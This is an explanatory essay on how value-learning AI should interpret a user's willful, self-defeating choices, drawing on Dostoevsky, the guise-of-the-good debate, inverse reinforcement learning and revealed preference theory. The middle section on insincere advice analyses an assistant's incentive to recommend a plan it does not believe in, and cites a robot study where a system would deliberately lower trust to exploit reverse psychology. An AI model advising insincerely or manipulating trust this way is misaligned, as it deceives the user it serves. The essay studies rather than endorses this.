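# Should aligned AI respect people's deliberately self-defeating choices?

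## What is a deliberately self-defeating choice?

A self-defeating choice is one that the chooser expects to leave them worse off by their own standards. Some people make such choices on purpose, out of pride or defiance, or because they want the decision to be their own. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether anyone can really do this. The question now matters to engineers too, because many AI systems infer what people want from what they do, and it is harder to infer what would benefit someone who knowingly picks the worse option. An aligned AI, meaning one that reliably acts on the values of the people it works for, needs some way of dealing with that person.

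Mara, an invented user of an AI assistant, has some spare money and a credit card debt. The assistant compares two plans. Under plan A, she repays the debt. Under plan B, she leaves the money idle in her account while the card keeps charging interest. The assistant scores each plan in units of utility, a measure of how well an outcome serves her, and plan A scores two units higher. Mara checks the figures and agrees with them, but she picks plan B because she refuses to be managed by a machine, and her choice leaves nobody else worse off.

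Mara's choice is self-defeating and it is also willful: she makes it on purpose, at least partly to assert that the decision is hers.

### Five look-alikes

Five other kinds of choice would also leave Mara's money idle and her debt unpaid, so her bank statement would look the same even if her thinking were quite different.

| Kind of choice | What would have to be true of Mara | What might bring her round to plan A |
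|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | She misreads the card's interest rate and thinks plan B costs her nothing | The correct rate |
| Slip | She means to choose plan A and taps the wrong button | A chance to undo |
| Weakness of will | She thinks plan A better and intends to follow it, but cannot bring herself to part with the cash today | An automatic payment that spares her the moment of decision |
| Self-sacrifice | She keeps the cash free for a brother who may need it, and accepts the interest as the price | News that her brother is provided for |
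| Unusual taste | She enjoys looking at a large balance, and enjoys it more than the interest hurts | Possibly nothing |
| Willful choice | She accepts that plan A is better and picks plan B so that the machine does not decide for her | Silence from the assistant |

Mara agreed about the figures, so she did not act out of ignorance, and she did not fumble. Weakness of will is harder to tell apart from what she did, since a weak-willed person also takes the option she judges worse. Raz (2016), in *The Guise of the Bad*, describes the weak-willed agent as acting for a reason that she believes other reasons defeat. For example, she eats food because it is tasty while thinking that she should not. Such a person lacks control. *Perverse Desire*, from the radio programme Philosophy Talk, contrasts someone eating a twelfth gummy bear, who would like to stop, with people who eat laundry soap, who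 if anything have too much willpower. If Mara were weak-willed, she would thank an assistant that moved the money before she could hesitate, whereas if she were willful, she would be furious with it.

In cases of self-sacrifice and unusual taste, the problem is that the score leaves something out. Two units may be exactly right as a measure of Mara's own finances but leave out her brother. If she has a taste for large balances, the score should include it from the start, and plan B may then score higher. Someone with an odd taste can still say what they find desirable, as Mara could by saying that she enjoys her bank balance. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when someone asks what for, replies that he just wants it. Tenenbaum (2013) explains in *Guise of the Good* that the example is meant to show that we do not understand such a desire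 until we see what the man finds desirable about the mud.

Real choices will often have mixed causes, and one cause can look like another. Raz describes "masking beliefs", which people form when a motive makes them deceive themselves about their reasons. For example, a man who wants revenge convinces himself that an accidental injury was deliberate. Similarly, Mara might talk herself into doubting the interest rate because she resents the source of the advice. She would then look ignorant when she was being defiant, and correcting her about the rate would do little good.

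### Dostoevsky's piano key

The best-known defence of the willful choice comes from the narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864; Constance Garnett's translation is on Project Gutenberg), a spiteful recluse who argues with an imaginary audience of reformers. Dostoevsky modelled the reformers on Nikolai Chernyshevsky, who wrote the novel *What Is to Be Done?* (1863). *Fyodor Dostoevsky and the Ungrateful Biped* (Farrell, 2023) quotes the novel's doctrine that "man is governed exclusively by the calculation of his own advantage". Chernyshevsky's heroes believe that people who calculate carefully will also be good, because human nature most desires the happiness of others.

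The narrator denies that people harm themselves only through ignorance. He insists that men have gone against their interests while "fully understanding their real interests", merely because they disliked the beaten track. He says the reformers' list of human advantages includes prosperity, wealth, freedom and peace but omits the "most advantageous advantage", which is a person's own unfettered choice, including caprice. He claims that "What man wants is simply independent choice, whatever that independence may cost". The freedom on the reformers' list is a pleasant condition to live in, whereas the narrator means the act of choosing, which may go against everything on the list, including that freedom.

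He expects the retort that this is "advantage all the same", so the reformers need only add it to their list. He replies that it will not stay on any list. If science drew up a table of human actions, like a table of logarithms, where everyone could look up what they were going to do, people would do something perverse to prove that they "still are men and not the keys of a piano". If someone calculated the perversity as well, they would go mad on purpose. In Mara's case, suppose the assistant notices her pride, adds three units to plan B for independence, finds that B now wins by one, and recommends B. If she wanted to avoid being managed, she now has a motive to repay the debt.

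That part of the argument is clever, and it identifies a real difficulty for anyone who wants to weigh independence as one good among others. The factual part is weaker. The narrator appeals to "millions of facts" about people acting against their interests, but the history he recites is mostly war and cruelty, which shows people harming others and is little evidence that they knowingly harmed themselves. He is also hard to take at his word, because near the end he swears that he believes nothing he has written, then says that perhaps he does believe it and suspects himself of "lying like a cobbler".

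Scanlan, in *The Case against Rational Egoism in Dostoevsky’s Notes from Underground*, points out that Dostoevsky often attacked the Russian radicals in his own voice in letters, notebooks and diaries, but that it is hard to tell how far his narrators speak for him. Farrell thinks the arguments against utopia are Dostoevsky's own, whatever he thought of the underground man. But Dostoevsky did not regard spite as the best use of freedom. In *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions*, a slightly earlier travel book, he praised a conscious and wholly unforced sacrifice of oneself for the sake of all. He had also meant to give the underground man a Christian alternative, and complained that the censors had cut it. The novel as printed therefore makes defiance look like the only way to prove that one is free, although Dostoevsky did not think it was.

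Psychologists study a similar but more common impulse called reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. Mara's irritation with her assistant is an example.

### Can anyone choose the worse option as such?

The narrator sometimes describes the person who defies his own interests as giving up lesser goods for a greater one, independence, and sometimes as wanting what he knows is bad for him. Philosophers have long disputed whether the second description can ever be true. According to a view called the guise of the good, it cannot, because people see whatever they desire or intentionally do as good in some way. Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant held this view, and Anscombe and Donald Davidson revived it in the twentieth century.

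The case for this view begins with how we explain actions. If Mara leaves her money idle and a friend asks why, the friend wants to know what she saw in it. A history of her nerve impulses would not answer the question, and neither would "no reason, and I can see nothing to be said for it". As Tenenbaum puts the central idea, intentional action is an exercise of reason, so explaining an action means showing what good it brought about from the agent's own point of view. That good need not be moral, or even large. In Raz's version, the agent need only believe that some feature of the action makes it good in at least one respect.

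Michael Stocker attacked this picture in "Desiring the Bad" (1979). He argued that people who are furious or humiliated often want to do harm, and that the harm itself attracts them. Most of his examples involve hurting someone else, but in one, a person whose day has gone badly decides to end it by ruining the little that he did accomplish. Boyle and Lavin reply in "Goodness and Desire" (2010) that we should look for the good in what the person takes himself to be doing, not in the damage. He takes himself to be getting even, which has at least a tinge of justice. They grant that taking revenge on a day is fanciful, but hold that even this is a primitive form of the desire for justice. Their reply seems strained for the ruined day. It works much better for Mara, who takes herself to be making up her own mind, since few people would deny that there is some good in that.

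David Velleman's objection is more fundamental, because it concerns what a desire is. *The Guise of the Good* (Velleman, 1992) compares desire with belief. Someone who believes a claim accepts it as true, and keeps or drops it depending on the evidence. Someone who imagines or assumes a claim also treats it as true, but without caring whether it is. This is why nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", though anyone can assume it for the sake of argument. Velleman says that defenders of the guise of the good think desire aims at the good as belief aims at the truth, and he sees no ground for that. In his view, a desire has to be for something that looks attainable, but it does not have to track what is worth having. People can therefore want a thing under the description "bad".

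Velleman's test case is Milton's Satan, who cries "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe had explained Satan's choice by supposing that he finds goodness slavish, so that the good of choosing evil is "my intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness of my will". Velleman objects that this gives us "a rather sappy Satan", who loves liberty and glory but pursues them in an unusual way. In another of Velleman's examples, a man in despair smashes crockery because it is a worthless thing to do, and would avoid it if he thought it would make him feel better. The man still does what makes sense given his mood, and Alex Gregory observes that Velleman seems to accept something like a "guise of reasons", the view that people act only in ways they think they have reason to.

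Raz tries to accommodate the hardest cases without giving up the guise of the good thesis. He imagines a "Luciferian" agent who wants to defy the limits of thought by making an action's badness a reason to do it. Raz argues that such an agent cannot succeed, because badness is no reason for anything, but that the agent may irrationally believe he has succeeded. Raz leaves open whether this is an exception to the thesis or another case of self-deception.

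The dispute is unresolved. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, says the objectors' underlying complaint is that the thesis gives a neat picture of human action when human action is not always neat. Tenenbaum, who defends the thesis, concedes that trading examples ends in stalemate.

Mara is much closer to Anscombe's Satan than to Velleman's. If asked what is good about plan B, she will say that she decided it herself. A defender of the guise of the good will then ask how much that is worth to her. If she thinks it is worth more than two units, plan B was the better option by her own standards, so her choice was never self-defeating and the assistant's score was incomplete. If she thinks it is worth less and still picks plan B, she acts for a reason that she believes other reasons outweigh, as weak-willed people do, except that she does it calmly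 and would do it again. Davidson allowed for this by separating a person's judgment of what is better, all things considered, from the judgment she finally acts on. Velleman would add a possibility that defenders of the guise of the good rule out, that Mara may choose plan B *because* it is worse, without seeing any compensating good in it. That could happen, but a willful choice is by definition meant to assert that the decision is one's own, so the purely perverse Mara must be rarer.

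The guise of the good is true of everybody if, as Thomas Hobbes held, a person calls good whatever he desires. On that definition, Mara's choice of plan B proves that she saw plan B as good, and any other choice would have proved the same about the option she chose. Tenenbaum reports the charge that this makes the thesis trivial, though he thinks a richer notion of the good can avoid the problem. Designers of AI systems commonly use something close to Hobbes's definition as a working assumption.

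### How a machine infers what Mara wants

Value learning means building an AI that infers what people want or value, instead of giving it a fixed goal. The system usually represents what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply the reward function and the system finds behavior that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from a person's behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to the economists' idea of revealed preference, the preference an observer attributes to someone based on their choices.

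Since nobody chooses perfectly, the system also needs an assumption about mistakes. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the choice)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function, so each equal step in utility multiplies the probability by the same factor. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Only the two-unit gap in utility between Mara's plans matters, so her chance of picking plan B is 1 / (1 + exp(2β)). With β at 0, she chooses at random and picks plan B half the time. With β at 1, she picks it about 12 percent of the time, and with β at 3, about once in 400 choices.

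Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from the best option in systematic ways that random noise cannot capture. Mara's choice is an example. She picked plan B because the assistant urged plan A on her, but if the two utilities describe only her finances, her predicted chance of picking B is the same whether the assistant urged A or kept quiet.

There are three ways to read her choice of plan B. It may have been an error, in which case plan A really is two units better for her and the assistant should keep steering her toward repayment. It may have expressed a preference, in which case she values choosing for herself and the assistant should correct the score, which left that value out. Or the decision may have been hers to make, whatever its merits. In that case the assistant has no right to move the money, even if it is correct about the two units and about her pride.

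## What does a value learner conclude when people choose against their own interest?

An assistant needs candidate explanations of Mara's behavior before it can learn from her choices. Suppose it has three and assumes β is 1.

- *She prefers A.* Plan A serves her better by two units, and she picks plan B only by mistake, with probability 0.12.
- *She prefers B.* Plan B serves her better by two units, and she picks it with probability 0.88.
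- *She defies advice.* She agrees that plan A is better, but rejects whichever plan the assistant recommends with probability 0.9.

Most people want to be rid of a card debt, so the assistant starts 98 percent sure that she prefers A and gives each of the other explanations 1 percent. After each choice she makes, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each explanation by how likely her choice was under that explanation, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Jeon, Milli and Dragan set out the general form in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats many kinds of human feedback as choices of this sort.

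The assistant recommends plan A, and Mara picks plan B. The three products are 0.98 × 0.119 ≈ 0.117, 0.01 × 0.881 ≈ 0.009 and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.87, 0.07 and 0.07. The table covers three more of her decisions. Its last column is for an assistant that considers only the two explanations other than defiance.

| What Mara has done | She prefers A | She prefers B | She defies advice | She prefers A, if defiance is not an option |
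|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Refused A once | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Refused A twice | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Refused A three times | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Then refused B and picked A | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The last column shows how an ordinary value learner would fare. After one refusal, it still assigns a 93 percent probability to Mara preferring A, treating her act of will as noise. After three, it assigns an 80 percent probability to her preferring B, treating the same act of will as a taste for idle money. It therefore recommends plan B. Mara refuses that too, and the probability that she prefers A returns to 64 percent, where it stood after two refusals, because one choice of A cancels one choice of B. The assistant then recommends plan A again, and she refuses again. This cycle can continue for as long as she likes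 without the assistant ever identifying why she refuses.

### A test that calls for insincere advice

Adding defiance to the list of explanations helps only if the assistant varies its advice. If it always recommends plan A, Mara would refuse with probability 0.88 if she preferred plan B and 0.9 if she were defying advice, so her refusals barely distinguish the two explanations. It would take 107 refusals in a row to make defiance ten times as likely as a preference for B, and even that figure depends on a tiny difference between two invented numbers. A single refusal of plan B would be nearly as informative. She would refuse it only 12 percent of the time if she preferred it, so a refusal multiplies the odds of defiance over a preference for B by about seven and a half.

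The trouble is that the assistant does not believe in plan B. After three refusals it gives 0.11 to her preferring A and 0.46 to her defying advice, and plan A is the better plan on both explanations. It is therefore 57 percent confident in plan A at the moment when the test requires it to recommend plan B. (The assistant that had never considered defiance could recommend B sincerely, but it could not make sense of the answer.)

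The assistant might instead test for defiance by saying nothing after Mara's third refusal. Suppose that a defiant Mara, left alone, would choose like anyone else who prefers A. If she then repays the debt, the probability of defiance rises to 0.74, the same as after the insincere recommendation. Silence is more honest, but this test requires an extra assumption about how she chooses without advice, and Mara already knows what the assistant thinks.

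Once the test has succeeded, the assistant has a reason to go on being insincere. On the probabilities in the table's last row, Mara has a 23 percent chance of repaying the debt if the assistant recommends repaying it, and an 82 percent chance if it recommends leaving the money idle. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found the same incentive in a simulated search mission. A robot scans a series of sites for threats and tells its human partner whether to put on heavy protective gear before going in. In one version of the simulation, a partner who distrusts the robot uses his own judgment. In the other, he does the opposite of what it recommends. In that second version, a robot that planned only for the success of the mission would give advice contrary to its own findings when trust was low, and might even lower trust deliberately so that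 it could exploit the reversal. The researchers added a reward for gaining trust to prevent this, and they report that it reduced the team's performance only slightly. The human partner was simulated with a formula, so the study is evidence of what the robot has an incentive to do, not of how often people behave like this.

### Why noise cannot stand in for defiance

A value learner needs a separate explanation for defiance, and expecting people to make more mistakes is not a substitute. Boltzmann mistakes are independent of one another, so a slip on Monday doesn't change the chance of one on Tuesday. Over many choices the slips average out, and the learner infers that whatever a person picks most often is better for them.

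The arithmetic is simple for two options. If someone picks plan B with long-run frequency *p*, the utility gap in B's favor that best fits the data is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / β

If Mara picks plan B nine times in ten, a learner with β = 1 will estimate that B is better for her by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. In fact, A is better for her by 2 units. More data will only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong answer, and changing β won't correct it. The estimate is 4.4 units in favor of B at β = 0.5 and 1.1 at β = 2, and it favors B at every other positive value too.

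A negative β would describe someone who picks worse options more often than better ones. With β at −1 and plan A better by two units, the formula predicts plan B 88 percent of the time, which fits Mara's refusals. But it makes the same prediction if β is 1 and she prefers B by two units, because β and utility enter the formula only as a product, and (−1) × 2 equals 1 × (−2). A learner that allows both signs therefore cannot tell a person with the opposite tastes from a person who seeks out what she likes least. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is dangerous, because a learner could mistake an expert at a task for someone trying to fail at it, and adopt a reward function that calls for the worst possible behavior.

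A negative β also gets Mara wrong. Someone with β at −1 wants the worse plan whoever recommends it, and would happily follow a recommendation of plan B. That fits Velleman's crockery-smasher, but Mara would refuse plan B too if the assistant urged it on her. She avoids whichever plan is recommended, so a negative β matches her choices only when the advice is good.

### Experiments with the wrong model

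Between 2019 and 2022, several groups measured how much a wrong model of human error harms value learning. They worked mainly with simulated people, because scoring a learner's guess requires knowing what the person really wanted, and nobody knows that about real people.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people by modifying the Bellman equation, the standard formula for choosing well over time. The equation defines the value of a situation as the most that any available action can bring, counting the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. Replacing this maximum with a noisy choice gives a Boltzmann-rational person. Changing the odds of where an action leads gives an optimist, a pessimist or someone who overestimates her control over chance. Changing the rewards gives someone who feels losses more keenly than gains,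 and changing the discount gives someone shortsighted.

The researchers placed these people in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, and measured how much probability an exact Bayesian learner ended up giving to the true one. When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess. But when it knew the bias, it could learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true for at least some strengths of every bias they tried except the exaggerated fear of losses.

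Their driving simulation shows how that can happen. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between two other cars, however much they cared about speed, so their driving revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they did not. Because this mistake depended on how much they cared about speed, the learner could use it to infer that preference. In many cases, the learner's model needed to include only the kind of bias a person had, not its strength.

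This is encouraging for shortsighted drivers, but less so for Mara. None of the altered equations includes an adviser, and even a correct model of pure defiance would not make her choices informative, because they would depend only on what the assistant recommends. If it recommends plan A, she rejects it nine times in ten, whether the plan is better for her by two units or by twenty. Her refusals therefore contain no information about her finances, and a learner with a correct model of her would have to get that information some other way. Her defiance would start to reveal what she values only if she gave in when the stakes were high enough.

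Since nobody can list every human bias in advance, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They fitted a neural network to a person's planner, the process that turns a reward function into behavior. They tested this on twelve kinds of simulated people who moved around grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some were shortsighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some also behaved noisily. The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward an agent could collect by acting on the inferred reward function.

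| What the learner did | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann noise | 80% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 3% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, although the neural network was a clumsy planner. For a simulated person who chose perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98 percent of the reward and the learned ones about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The bottom row matters more here, because without some initial belief that people are roughly competent, a learner has no protection against the reversed reading of their behavior, in which they are failing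 on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann had already proved in 2018 that behavior alone is not enough to separate a person's planner from their rewards. The method depends on this belief in competence, which Mara's behavior contradicts.

A simpler remedy is to keep the Boltzmann formula but measure β instead of guessing it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people a known goal, estimated β from how reliably they pursued it, and then used that value to infer unknown goals. In simulation, this worked better than the usual default of β = 1 for people who were shortsighted or cared only about the peaks of an experience, but it did not help with optimists. A learner that knew the true bias often did much better still. In a small study with seven volunteers, the fitted value helped when people steered through a grid with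 slippery controls. It made no difference when they only compared two routes, which they did almost perfectly.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. They proved part of the reason, which is that once a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. In Mara's case, if the assistant had assumed a β of 3, a single refusal would have cut the probability that she prefers A from 0.98 to 0.11. With a β of 0.5, that probability would still have been 0.63 after three refusals. A low β slows the error, but enough refusals would still lead the assistant to conclude that she doesn't prefer A.

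Calibration could even make things worse for her. Suppose the assistant measures her β on budgeting exercises without giving advice. She scores highly because she is good with figures and has nobody to defy. If the assistant then uses that high β for a decision on which it has advised her, it will take her first refusal as strong evidence that she likes plan B.

### How wrong can the model afford to be?

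Every model of human behavior is wrong to some degree, so it matters a great deal whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that when actions vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person who deviates from the model by that small amount, but for whom the squared distance between the true and inferred reward functions is more than half the maximum possible. Such a person is highly contrived, because they deviate from the model at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe.

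The encouraging result excludes such people by assuming that choice probabilities are *strongly log-concave* in the rewards. Roughly, this means that the probabilities change smoothly with what the person values, without reversing direction. Under that assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person, so better models yield better estimates of what people want. In experiments with gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, the reward error fell along with the model error. The same happened when the researchers used the play of ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash.

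Hong and colleagues explain their log-concavity assumption with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Mara does make this kind of switch because, unlike the ten players who crashed while trying to land, she deliberately picks the plan the assistant doesn't recommend. Suppose plan A starts out slightly worse than plan B, so the assistant recommends B and she picks A. If plan A then improves until the assistant recommends it, she switches to B. Her choice probabilities jump at the point where the advice changes, which violates the assumption, so the reassuring bound does not apply to her.

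Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate under two definitions of success. The lenient definition requires the inferred reward function to have the same best behavior as the true one, while the strict definition requires both to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

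A Boltzmann learner is guaranteed to succeed by the lenient definition if and only if people take every action some of the time and the best actions most often. People can meet this condition while occasionally acting against their own interest. If Mara defied only one recommendation in four, the learner would put plan A ahead by 1.1 units instead of two, but would still recommend it. If she refused more often than she accepted, the guarantee would no longer hold and the learner would recommend the wrong plan.

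By the strict definition, a Boltzmann learner tolerates only a wrong value of β, and only if the true value is positive. A learner that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error by either definition.

None of the standard models is robust to mistakes about how strongly a person discounts the future or what the person's actions lead to, even when those mistakes look harmless. Many reward functions predict the same behavior because they differ only in rewards that cancel out over time, and the discount rate determines which rewards cancel. If the learner has that rate slightly wrong, rewards that should cancel no longer do. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two reward functions, Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny error in the discount rate makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward function and the true one. Mara's debt gives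 her cash today in exchange for interest later, so this problem affects an assistant advising her even when she is in a docile mood.

Hong and colleagues, by contrast, derived a bound on the damage from a wrong discount, and the bound shrinks as the mistake gets smaller. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity and a single best-fitting reward function, whereas Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can be sure of when it rules out no reward function in advance. These are worst-case results, and a learner may do well in practice without a guarantee. Skalse and Abate make the same point about another of their theorems, which covers small disturbances of observed behavior and whose proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between all outcomes.

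*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, and shows that the inference also tolerates people being slightly mistaken about their goal. Its proofs require that some reward function close to the true one explains what the person does. But for Mara, the reward function that best explains nine refusals in ten is about four units away from the true one and has the opposite sign.

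### Putting the adviser into the model

All of these learners observe a person acting alone, but an assistant is part of the situation it observes. Research on robots that give advice has begun to account for this. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), the robot updates its estimate of how much its partner cares about health relative to time whenever the partner accepts or rejects a recommendation, just as Mara's assistant does. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) adds distrust to the model, so that people accept advice with a probability that depends on how much they trust the robot, and otherwise make their own Boltzmann choice.

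Distrust of this kind doesn't change what the assistant infers about Mara's tastes. She can refuse plan A only when she ignores the advice and chooses for herself. If her trust is *t*, the chance of a refusal is (1 − *t*) × 0.12 if she prefers A and (1 − *t*) × 0.88 if she prefers B. The factor (1 − *t*) appears in both, so it cancels. For a given level of trust, her refusals therefore move the assistant toward "she prefers B" exactly as fast as before. To detect defiance, the assistant needs a model in which the advice itself makes her less likely to choose A, such as the reverse-psychology model.

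*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) comes closer, because its users deliberately ignore some recommendations to stop a platform from reshaping their tastes. Mara would recognize that motive, but they are protecting preferences they already have, while she goes against one of hers to make the decision herself. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops a different assumption, that a person's way of choosing stays fixed while the machine observes them. Mara would presumably change her habits if she noticed that the assistant had started recommending plan B to get her to pick plan A, and the 0.9 in the table would then be out of date.

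The chatbots people use learn from human choices mostly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, usually by the Boltzmann formula with the same β for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives each comparison its own β. A language model estimates how likely it is that a known bias, such as the gambler's fallacy, led to the rater's choice. The more likely that is, the closer β moves to 0 and the less the choice counts.

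To test the method, they took questions designed to trigger such biases and simulated raters who favored the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of their two question sets, a model trained with a fixed β answered correctly about 2 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for a model with no such training and 68 percent for one trained with the adjustable β. The gain depended on how well the judge detected each bias. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, and by at most one point for the four it could barely detect.

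The method can treat Mara's refusals in two ways. If the judge flags them as biased, β falls toward 0, and even a hundred refusals leave the assistant almost as sure as before that she prefers A. If the judge does not flag them, β stays near 1, and after three refusals the assistant concludes that she likes leaving her money idle. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They respond that they do it only where decades of experiments have shown that people reason badly, and the questions they used had answers that a judge could check. The question of whether Mara should run her own finances has no such answer, and she has made no error of reasoning for the judge to find.

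## Can choices alone show what a person values?

Economists met the problem of Mara's refusals long before computer scientists did, and some solved it by defining preference in terms of choice. According to revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s, someone who picks x when she could have had y reveals that she prefers x to y. Her utility is a number that is higher for whatever she prefers. Older models derived choice from preference, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, whereas this theory starts from choice and treats preference as a formal summary of it. It requires only that choices be consistent, chiefly through the *weak axiom*, which says that someone who has revealed a preference for x over y must never pick y when x is available.

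In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) called this approach "definitional egoism". Whatever Mara picks counts as best for her, as it does on Hobbes's definition of the good, and the same would be true of a saint or a fanatic. People can avoid being classed as egoists only by choosing inconsistently. Mara does this when she switches to plan A because the assistant recommends plan B. The theorist must then conclude that she is inconsistent or that her tastes have changed, although she had the same motive both times.

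Sen has two objections to the theory. Choices are not the only source of information about what people want, and a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's welfare may be only one.

A person may also act from what Sen calls commitment, which *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists as the third of his motives, after self-interest and sympathy. Suppose Mara keeps her cash available to help her brother. If his troubles make her miserable and helping him makes her feel better, she acts from sympathy. If she helps because she promised to, and expects to be worse off for it, she acts from commitment. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, explains that commitment separates what a person chooses from her own welfare. Sen's examples include voting and telling the truth when a lie would be to one's advantage, but he does not assume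 that commitments are always admirable.

Sen's concept of commitment would let an economist take Mara's refusal seriously without pretending that it is good for her. If she holds as a principle that no machine should run her finances, choosing plan B leaves her two units worse off but is not a mistake. But most of Sen's examples concern duties and loyalties to other people, and a flash of temper hardly counts as commitment. An observer who saw only her choices could not tell whether she had refused on principle or out of temper.

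*Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen's wider complaint that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual behavior. Sen says that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". An AI ignores the same distinctions if it uses a single inferred reward function both to predict what Mara will do and to decide what would help her.

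Revealed preference theory is easier to defend in a more modest form. Critics often object that a choice reveals nothing until we know what the person thought she was choosing between, so the theory needs the mental states it was meant to avoid. Johanna Thoma replies in "In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory" (2021) that economists need to refer to mental states only to describe the options as the chooser sees them, and can still treat preference itself as a pattern in behavior. Mara's options would then include "repaying on the machine's advice" and "repaying unprompted", and under those descriptions her choices are consistent. That is enough for a scientist who wants to forecast what she will do, but an assistant must also work out what would be good for her, which a consistent pattern of refusals doesn't settle.

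### Purified preferences

Many behavioral economists doubt that choices are a reliable guide to welfare, because choices often depend on details that should not matter. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and asked at which prices they would sell it. Both groups were deciding whether to leave with a mug or with money. Yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers, and nothing in the experiment shows which figure was mistaken.

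The usual response is preference purification, in which the economist treats inconsistent choices as errors, works out what the person would have chosen without those errors, and counts her as better off if she gets it. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized nudges, judge what is good for people by the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

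Purification is sometimes uncontroversial. When energy companies sell identical power at different complicated tariffs and a customer ends up on an expensive one, nobody doubts that she would rather pay less. Purification doesn't change Mara's choice of Plan B, though an assistant might want to purify it because the plan looks much like an expensive tariff. She already meets the standard, since neither ignorance nor weakness of will explains her choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, includes conformity but not defiance among his examples of flaws that distort preferences. He lists knowingly acting against one's own interests as a separate reason why satisfying a preference may fail to make someone better off.

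Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes each of us has an inner reasoner who makes no errors and has complete, consistent preferences, which our faulty psychology distorts. Nobody has shown that this inner reasoner exists. They imagine Joe, who visits a cafeteria and takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts do not settle which is better overall, he too may take whichever is more prominent without making an error of reasoning. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference for the cafeteria's manager to discover.

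A perfected Mara would know what the interest costs her and how much she dislikes being managed. Whether the dislike outweighs two units might still have no answer, and her choice might still depend on the assistant's tone. (Hausman himself accepts that sound reasoning need not rank every pair of options, and in a reply to him, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticize.)

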